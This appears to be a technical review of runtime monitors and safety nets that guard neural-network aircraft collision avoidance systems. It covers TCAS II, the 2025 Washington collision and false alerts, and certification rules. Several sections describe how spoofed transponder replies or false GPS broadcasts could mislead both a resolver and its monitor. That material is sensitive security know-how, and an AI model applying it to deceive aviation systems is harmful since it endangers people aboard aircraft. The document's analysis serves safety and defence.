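Only the 6,000-foot bound covers the error. With bounds of 1,000 and 3,000 feet, the aircraft still avoid an NMAC because the 25-second threshold leaves some margin, but the guarantee no longer applies. An attacker could also introduce a larger error. If the reported range were 12,000 feet too long, a monitor built for errors of up to 6,000 feet would again intervene at a true range of 4,000 feet, and the aircraft would pass about 420 feet apart.

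Some errors, such as those from GPS reflections off buildings, are limited in size. The position errors that Zongo and colleagues simulated, up to 60 metres along each axis, could make the reported distance between two drones wrong by about 170 metres. To guarantee 100 metres of real separation, a filter would have to keep the reported distance above 270 metres. That might be acceptable on a quiet route, but it would cause many interventions where routes merge. This margin may also fail against an attacker who broadcasts a false position, because the error can exceed 60 metres.

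## Can TCAS or another conventional system serve as an independent check?

TCAS II, which airliners already carry, can help check an intruder's broadcast position because it times radio replies from the other aircraft and does not depend on that aircraft's GPS. It could expose some of the false data that mislead both a neural resolver and its monitor. But TCAS II uses the altitude the intruder reports without verifying it, gives no advisories close to the ground, and responds to false replies as if they were real.

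### How TCAS II locates an intruder

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to a query. About once a second, TCAS II sends out queries, called interrogations, and measures how long each reply takes. With c as the speed of light, the range is:

range = c × (time until the reply arrives − the transponder's fixed delay) / 2

The result is halved because the signal travels out and back. In the invented head-on encounter, the tracker reports a range of 12,000 feet when the intruder is 6,000 feet away. Not counting the fixed delay, a reply from 12,000 feet would take about 24 millionths of a second, but this one would arrive in about 12. TCAS II would therefore measure 6,000 feet, whatever position the intruder was broadcasting.

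TCAS II relies on reported altitude instead of measuring it. According to FAA slides, it takes the intruder's altitude from the intruder's reply and the ownship's altitude from the ownship's transponder. If the intruder's altimeter is wrong, the reply is wrong too. The business jet that climbed out of Paris with faulty instruments would have answered an interrogation with the same false altitude that had already misled its crew and the controller.

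TCAS measures an intruder's bearing with the ownship's antenna. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that this measurement is not precise enough to determine which way the intruder is heading. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the error can reach 30 degrees, which would misplace an intruder five nautical miles away by more than 2.5 nautical miles. TCAS II advises only climbs and descents, so its advice could contradict that of a resolver like VCAS but cannot be used to check the turns that HCAS advises.

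The Flight Safety Foundation gives the required range for reliable surveillance as 14 nautical miles. At 1,200 knots, the highest closing speed TCAS II is designed for, two aircraft would close that distance in 42 seconds.

### Checking a broadcast against a measurement

With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its position by GPS and broadcasts it with its velocity about once a second. This gives receivers more precise traffic data than TCAS II does, including the direction of flight. But the receiver takes no measurements of its own, so any error in the sender's GPS position also appears in the receiver's data. Remote ID, a broadcast that identifies drones to people nearby, also usually contains a GPS position, so neither system can confirm that a GPS position is right.

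According to the NTSB, ACAS X interrogates an intruder's transponder to validate its ADS-B data, and can continue to give advisories from the replies alone if the data prove invalid. When an intruder sends ADS-B but has no transponder, ACAS Xa can issue a traffic alert, which warns the crew about a nearby aircraft, but not an advisory, which would tell them to manoeuvre. A false ADS-B broadcast without matching replies should therefore not be enough to make an airliner climb or descend.

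This protection does not work in reverse. ACAS X accepts an intruder that replies to interrogations but sends no ADS-B, because some real aircraft do that.

TCAS II is not always isolated from GPS either. Some units have hybrid surveillance, which follows certain aircraft by their ADS-B broadcasts and starts interrogating them when they become more of a concern. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, describes current collision alerts as based on interrogation alone. But ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that jumps in the broadcast position sometimes caused false advisories when a unit switched from listening to interrogating. Another ICAO document says that a service bulletin and an airworthiness directive have since introduced a fix. An engineer who wants to use TCAS II as a check on GPS would have to find out which kind of unit the aircraft carries.

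The ACAS X cross-check is not yet in use on airliners. The ACAS Xa standards were complete in 2018, but the NTSB found in its 2026 report that no operational systems had been deployed. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify for European airspace.

### Separate logic, shared signals

How independent TCAS II is of a neural resolver depends on the part in question.

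| Part | Separate from the resolver's? | What the two may share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | Yes | Nothing, since people wrote the TCAS II rules by hand |
| Intruder's range | Yes, if the resolver uses only GPS broadcasts | The same replies, if one tracker supplies both |
| Intruder's altitude | Rarely | The intruder's altimeter and transponder |
| Ownship's altitude | Rarely | The ownship's altimeter |
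| Radio frequency | No, if the resolver uses ADS-B | Transponder replies and most airliners' ADS-B use the same one |
| Antenna and power | Depends on the installation | Antennas, cables and electrical supply |

The logic is the easiest part to make independent, and TCAS II is better for this than its successor, ACAS Xa. A network trained on an ACAS X table learns the table's faults, and ACAS Xa chooses its advisories from a table produced by the same method, so both could make the same mistake even with perfect data. TCAS II does not use such a table, so it would make that mistake only for a different reason.

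Separate logic helps only if the systems are connected in a way that uses it. Unlike a Simplex monitor, TCAS II never checks the network's proposed advisory. It computes its own from the positions of the aircraft, and most of the time it issues none.

The network's advisory may be unsafe even when TCAS II issues no advisory of its own. There may be no threat, but the intruder may also lack a working transponder, in which case TCAS II offers no protection, according to the NTSB. If the intruder replies without giving its altitude, TCAS II can issue a traffic alert but no advisory. The ownship may also be too low for TCAS II to issue one.

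### No advisories near the ground

On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet on final approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet carried TCAS II. The helicopter did not, but its transponder was replying to interrogations, so the jet's system could track it. Wagner (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation of the NTSB's findings, that the jet's crew received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision. They never received a resolution advisory, although the system was working as designed.

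TCAS II withholds all advisories below 900 feet above the ground when the aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet was at about 300 feet when the aircraft collided. An airliner on approach typically descends at around 700 feet per minute, so TCAS II gives it no advisories for more than the last minute of flight.

The designers chose these limits because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart had been triggering needless advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these advisories easier to avoid, but the NTSB found that nobody had ever adjusted the limits.

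The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the accident mainly to a helicopter route too close to the runway approach and to over-reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also lists the limitations of both aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor.

ACAS Xa would have helped only a little in its present form. In simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic alert eight seconds earlier than TCAS II, but it has the same height limits. When the investigators lowered the limit for advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. (Wagner's slides do not give the distance used to define a near mid-air collision.) In a separate simulation, fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, the helicopter variant, cut the risk by more than half with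 the jet's limits unchanged. The NTSB has asked the FAA to evaluate whether the limits for ACAS Xa can be lowered.

TCAS II therefore cannot serve as a Simplex fallback below its height limits, so a neural resolver that was still active there would need a different fallback.

### The false alerts of March 2025

A month after the collision, crews approaching the same airport received advisories to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that the false alerts on 1 March affected at least a dozen flights and led some crews to abandon their landings. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

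Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing on 27 March that the cause was counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy on the same radio band as TCAS. The FAA had warned them against using that band, he said. Asked whether this account was accurate, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, replied "Yes, sir, that is correct", FlightGlobal reported. The Secret Service denied involvement and told FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the Washington area on the day in question.

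In an April letter to two cabinet secretaries, the House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), citing an FAA briefing, wrote that the agency's analysis of radio signals had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. According to the letter, the FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range with filters to prevent interference, but the Secret Service operated it outside those terms and did not notify the FAA. The letter asks whether the system was being tested or was responding to a possible drone. If it was responding to one, the Secret Service could have been right that it conducted no test, even though its equipment caused the alerts.

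The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Secret Service, had by then opened an internal investigation. A non-exhaustive search turned up no published findings from it. Longo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neither the FAA nor the NTSB had released an official explanation.

Their own reconstruction uses recorded radio calls and the messages that aircraft automatically transmit during an advisory. It covers just over three hours on the morning of 1 March and identifies ten affected aircraft. Eight received advisories, and three of those abandoned their landings. The other two received only traffic alerts. The congressional letter counts ten advisories, but it covers the first week of March and includes Coast Guard aircraft.

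Several facts suggest that the intruder was false:

- Nearly all of the 110 messages placed it at 2,300 feet, and the few exceptions look like transmission errors. Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by the surveillance company Aireon, found the same constant altitude.
- No pilot reported seeing it, although the median measured range was only 0.2 nautical miles and at least two flights had clearance for a visual approach.
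- Controllers had no known traffic there on radar.
- The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and were built between 2004 and 2021, so a shared equipment fault is unlikely.

The measured ranges don't fit an object at a single fixed point. Either the intruder moved along with each successive aircraft, or the ranges were false. Longo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a ground transmitter that produced false ranges, which they find consistent with the counter-drone account.

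They go further and describe the events as consistent with a deliberate cyberattack. The evidence strongly supports a false aircraft but only weakly supports hostile intent, because a counter-drone system could have produced the same signals without anyone meaning to affect airliners.

TCAS II's response matters more for the design of a monitor than the cause does. TCAS II contains no neural network, and there is no sign that its rules malfunctioned. It received replies indicating a nearby aircraft slightly above, so it advised the crews to descend. They were at roughly 1,200 feet, close to the lowest height at which TCAS II gives that advisory. If TCAS II had been guarding a neural resolver that correctly advised "clear of conflict", it would have replaced that advice with an incorrect instruction to descend.

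### Two intruders that sent no ADS-B

In the January collision, TCAS II detected a helicopter that was not broadcasting ADS-B. It also reported an intruder without ADS-B in the March alerts, but almost certainly no aircraft was there.

An engineer who pairs a resolver that uses only ADS-B with a guard that uses only interrogation must decide what happens when they disagree. If the guard always overrides the resolver, the aircraft will follow false advisories like those in March. If the system responds only to intruders that both sources detect, the aircraft will ignore the helicopter. As with two altimeters that disagree, the engineer cannot tell which source is wrong.

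Ground radar might have shown whether another aircraft was present in these two cases. The NTSB notes that FAA radars could track the helicopter and that ground stations could relay its position to aircraft with ADS-B receivers, but the jet did not have one. In the March case, radar showed no such aircraft. However, air traffic control also relies heavily on transponder replies, so an aircraft whose transponder has failed can be hard to see on radar.

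### What laboratory tests and CISA found

Before these events, *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) had reported the first working attacks that used false radio signals to deceive TCAS II. Earlier attempts had failed. In tests on a certified aircraft test system, without a crew in flight, the researchers made non-existent aircraft appear on the display and triggered advisories to avoid them. They put the maximum range of the attack at 4.2 kilometres.

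CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on the findings in January 2025. The advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, lists two weaknesses, both in version 7.1 and earlier.

| | False aircraft | Suppressed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Possible effect | Non-existent traffic on the display and unwanted advisories | TCAS II stops giving advisories |
| Aircraft affected | Those with TCAS II | Those with TCAS II and an older transponder |
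| Severity score (out of 10) | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Mitigation | None available | Newer transponder standard, or an upgrade to ACAS X |

When TCAS II serves as a guard, false aircraft lead to needless overrides, and suppressed advisories prevent necessary ones. A monitor that treated the absence of a TCAS II advisory as approval would be especially vulnerable to suppression.

CISA judged that both weaknesses require very specific conditions and are unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, and it knew of no case where they had been. Longo and colleagues dispute this in their 2026 study because the March alerts happened to aircraft in flight. The alerts support their argument about feasibility, since they suggest that false traffic can reach several airliners over a period of hours. If the source was a government system, however, the alerts are poor evidence of how likely a malicious attack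 is.

Moving to ACAS X would fix the suppression problem. It is much less certain to stop false aircraft like those in March, because ACAS X still issues advisories based on transponder replies when it has no valid ADS-B data to compare them with.

### Small drones may have no second source

All of this assumes that the aircraft can interrogate others and that the intruder can reply. The European Union exempts uncrewed aircraft from its requirement to carry a collision avoidance system such as TCAS II. Versions of ACAS X for drones exist, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (April 2025) reported that none of the forthcoming variants had been approved for use in European airspace.

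Small drones often have no transponder either, so TCAS II on a nearby airliner or helicopter cannot detect them. Even if it could, it would give no advisories within a few hundred feet of the ground, where small drones mostly fly.

The delivery drones that Zongo and colleagues simulate rely on one another's GPS broadcasts. On such drones, a second computer with hand-written rules would add independent logic but would still use the same broadcasts. A small radar or a camera could supply independent data, but the drone would have to carry and power it.

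## What do regulators and standards ask of such a safeguard?

To get a guarded network approved, an applicant must show an aviation authority that the guard works and that its data can be trusted. Standards and draft guidance describe the first kind of evidence in some detail but are less specific about the second. The definitions in the main runtime assurance standard call for checked data, and under European guidance, engineers should verify independence wherever their safety assessment requires it. Neither passage explicitly requires a monitor to use data that the network does not use.

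### Checked data under ASTM F3269

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers this kind of design. It applies to any "complex function", including neural networks, that has not gone through the usual aviation design checks. The committee wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but parts of it may also suit crewed ones.

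The Simplex architecture places a monitor, a switch and a fallback around the network. F3269 has the same three parts, though it calls the fallback a recovery function, and adds an input manager that prepares data for the others. All four must be "assured", meaning that the designer has evidence that they were developed as rigorously as the safety assessment requires. The network can remain unassured, and the designer can upgrade it after certification with little change to the approval.

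ASTM also defines where such a system offers protection:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions one monitoring function covers, and each R is the set one recovery function covers. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the conditions found in both. Suppose a monitor detects a dangerous advisory 300 feet above the ground and the only recovery function is TCAS II, which gives no advisories at that height. The system does not cover this encounter, even though the monitor worked.

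The input manager is the component that matters most for failures in inputs shared by the monitor and the network. It accepts both assured and unassured data, then "validates and performs consistency checking, and outputs assured data" to the other components. Unassured data "may not be directly used and trusted by" run-time assurance components. A monitor therefore may not accept an unassured broadcast position just because the network accepts it.

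Dynamic consistency, a technique that F3269 defines, comes close to requiring independent data. In this technique, "independently measured variables are checked for consistency" against a model of how they should behave. Suppose two aircraft close at 400 feet per second, but a false GPS signal makes the broadcast range shrink by only 350 feet per second. A radar on the ownship would measure the true rate, and after ten seconds the radar and broadcast ranges would differ by 500 feet. Without the radar, the input manager could check only the false track, which might be perfectly smooth.

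The definition describes a method of checking but does not require the monitor to use different data sources from the network. Assured data can still be false. A certified GPS receiver can process a deceptive signal as designed, and the business jet that climbed out of Paris in 2022 broadcast a false altitude from certified instruments.

### EASA's limit on critical functions

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), by contrast, expects evidence about the network itself, whether or not it has a runtime safeguard. This evidence, which EASA calls learning assurance, covers the training data, the training process and the finished model.

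The guidance classifies systems by how much authority a person keeps. A resolver that advises a pilot, who then flies the manoeuvre, would probably be Level 1. If an autopilot flies it while the pilot can still intervene, the system is Level 2. At Level 3, a person steps in only after an alert, or nobody oversees the system. The delivery drones that Zongo and colleagues simulate would probably be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover. Their network was also trained by reinforcement learning, which EASA added only in its next draft.

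EASA also limits how critical a machine learning function can be. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware a development assurance level from A to E, with A for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. For now, EASA will accept machine learning only if the part of the system that contains it, the "AI/ML constituent", includes no item at level A or B. Christensen and colleagues write that an incorrect collision avoidance advisory could have catastrophic consequences. If a safety assessment assigned the network level A or B for that reason, EASA would not currently accept it.

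Engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level if an independent one protects against its failures. Issue 02 restricts this practice, stating that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents." Whether a reduction is allowed could therefore depend on where the constituent's boundary lies. A safety net and its network work as one unit, so they may well count as a single constituent. A Simplex monitor outside the constituent might have the higher level while the network has a lower one. The wording seems to allow that argument, but an applicant would have to persuade EASA.

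The next draft may relax the limit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could receive a one-level reduction, except for the most catastrophic failures.

### What a monitor can make up for

EASA recognises a role for guards in its scheme. If an applicant can only partly meet the learning assurance objectives, changes to the system's architecture may compensate. Engineers can also look for regions of the input space where the network makes more errors and propose architectural protection there. The unsafe regions that Teuber and colleagues found in VCAS would be a natural starting point.

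EASA allows a verified monitor to compensate for a network that nobody can fully verify, but this allowance does not extend to the safety assessment or the information security assessment. The applicant therefore still has to assess what happens when the monitor receives false data.

EASA also expects systems to detect inputs outside the operational design domain (the conditions the network was built for) and to remain safe when they occur. It considers this relatively simple for systems with few inputs. For HCAS, a program could check that the range is between 0 and 56,000 feet and that both aircraft are flying at 200 feet per second. This would catch an aircraft flying too fast, but not the earlier 6,000-foot range error, because the true and false ranges are both inside the domain.

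Issue 02 addresses independence most directly for cases where engineers duplicate a function to improve reliability. They should confirm the benefit, for example by checking that "items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors". The same reasoning applies to a monitor, although it checks a function instead of duplicating it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives an unsafe advisory in one dangerous encounter in 1,000 and the monitor misses one unsafe advisory in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both systems fail in one encounter in a million. A false track that misleads both in one encounter in 10,000 would raise that rate roughly a hundredfold, to about 101 in a million. Tests with accurate data would not reveal this correlation, so the check is useful only if engineers also test with false data.

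EASA leaves it to the safety assessment to determine which items must be independent, and does not list separate sensors as a standing requirement for monitors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in general, EASA does not prescribe how to meet its objectives.

The new draft may go further for Level 3 systems. The blog post describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace a human supervisor, but it does not specify whether "independent" means separate software, separate data or both.

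### Does a safety net meet the objectives by construction?

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), make the most specific certification claim for any of the guards in this field. They argue that a safety net, the stored table of corrections for a network's known errors, meets three of EASA's objectives by construction:

- **LM-04** requires a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on known ones.
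- **LM-10** requires engineers to verify the trained network against its requirements.
- **IMP-11** requires the same for the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft.

Engineers normally have to estimate the first of these:

expected error in operation ≤ error on known examples + generalisation gap

If a network is wrong on 0.4% of known examples and its error rate on new ones could be up to 2 percentage points higher, errors have to be allowed for in 2.4% of cases. EASA adds that such figures are averages, which can hide weaknesses like the low agreement on turns that Boniol and colleagues found.

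A safety net makes the estimate unnecessary. The network receives only grid points as inputs, and Christensen and colleagues compared its output with the table at all of them, so the gap is zero. The stored corrections bring the error to zero as well. The system must give the table's advisory at each grid point, and the same comparison verifies this requirement in every case.

This argument is sound for LM-04 and LM-10 as far as that requirement goes. To meet IMP-11, an applicant would still have to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's processor or an exact simulation of it.

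EASA's proposed Issue 03 creates another gap by splitting LM-04 into two objectives, one for a limit derived in advance and one for a check afterwards. Christensen and colleagues state that their argument applies equally well under the new draft, but the comparison meets only the second objective. They acknowledge that theoretical limits are still too loose to meet the first for large networks. A useful limit may be possible for their own small networks, but they do not provide one.

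The demonstration also covers a much smaller problem than the real one.

| | HCAS or VCAS | Full ACAS X specification |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each aircraft (turn advisories) | 200 ft/s only | 0 to about 1,013 ft/s |
| Head-on closing speed | about 400 ft/s | up to about 2,025 ft/s |
| Range to the intruder | up to 56,000 ft | up to about 85,000 ft |
| Vertical speed (climb and descent advisories) | up to 6,000 ft/min | up to 10,000 ft/min |
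| Turns and climbs combined | No | Yes, in ACAS Xu |

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the work a demonstration of the method on "a faithful but reduced surrogate". Storing the corrections is harder than running the comparison, which should scale well. At the speed Jia and Rinard reported for one processor core, checking 1.2 billion states would take about 20 minutes, although larger networks would need longer.

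Christensen and colleagues note that even their worst network would be certifiable, because the stored corrections fix every error. By the same reasoning, a network that was always wrong would also qualify if the whole table were stored beside it. The argument therefore depends on the table, which an authority would first have to accept as the specification, including the faults that Jeannin and colleagues found in earlier versions. The authority would also have to accept the rounding of inputs to the grid.

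None of the three objectives covers whether the input is true. The safety net is intended for European Class C airspace, which is controlled, and Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft there broadcasts its position by ADS-B. They also assume that the pilot judges whether an advisory is safe to fly before following it. If a broadcast is false, the safety net can return the table's advisory for the wrong encounter and still fully meet LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11. An applicant would have to address that failure in the safety and security assessments.

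### The assurance case for ACAS Xu

An assurance case consists of a safety claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Christensen and colleagues describe one that Gabreau and colleagues published in 2022 for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller. In that controller's design, Damour and colleagues used boxes to decide where the network could be trusted. Several engineers worked on both the design and the assurance case.

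The case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. The table is the formal specification. The evidence that the controller matches it includes formal verification of generalisation and performance measurements.

The engineers matched this evidence to the objectives of AS6983, a planned standard for machine learning in aviation. Two industry groups, SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114, are developing it together. Christensen and colleagues described the standard as forthcoming in August 2026, so nobody could yet use the case to show compliance with a finished version. Gabreau and colleagues also released no implementation that others could check.

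Like the DLR argument, this case addresses whether the controller reproduces the table. It would need a separate branch to show that the tracker's estimate is good enough for the table's output to be safe.

### Deliberate interference

Aviation rules treat attacks separately from ordinary failures. In 2020, EASA amended its certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft to cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on board or on the ground. A forged traffic broadcast seems to fit that description. The accompanying guidance, AMC 20-42, also applies to airborne systems that contain machine learning.

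An applicant has to identify the security risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and verify that the protections work. EASA says verification should combine analysis, reviews and "security-oriented robustness testing". For a guarded resolver, this should mean attacking the complete system, including the monitor. No published study of a proved collision avoidance shield seems to have done this.

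The security assessment could lead an applicant to give the monitor its own sensor, to reduce the risk that one forged signal misleads both the network and the monitor. But the applicant only has to make the risk acceptable, so it could propose another solution, such as a filter that allows for a bounded error. The authority would then have to decide whether an attacker could exceed the bound.

### Status in late 2026

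No finished set of rules covers a neural collision avoidance system guarded by a runtime monitor or shield. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI regulations, which contain general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to specific areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper until 12 August.

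The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. EASA writes general objectives before it approves applications, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, working through new technical questions with each applicant in documents called issue papers. An FAA employee helped Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind a revision of F3269, but this does not mean the agency accepts the standard for collision avoidance.

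| Document | Latest known status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition active | Voluntary standard |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Guidance, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026, comments closed in August | Draft guidance |
| EASA's first AI regulations | Proposed November 2025, responses to comments pending in September 2026 | Not yet law |
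| SAE and EUROCAE standard AS6983 | Forthcoming in August 2026 | None yet |
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | A plan, not a requirement |
| AMC 20-42 on information security | Applicable | One accepted way to meet existing rules |

Authorities can ask about data shared by a network and its monitor before the new rules are in place. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA suggests questions for early talks with applicants, including whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how the operator will detect cyber threats and unexpected behaviour in service. The list does not include a question about where a monitor gets its data, but an authority could use the question about conditions to request tests in which the network and its monitor receive the same false track.
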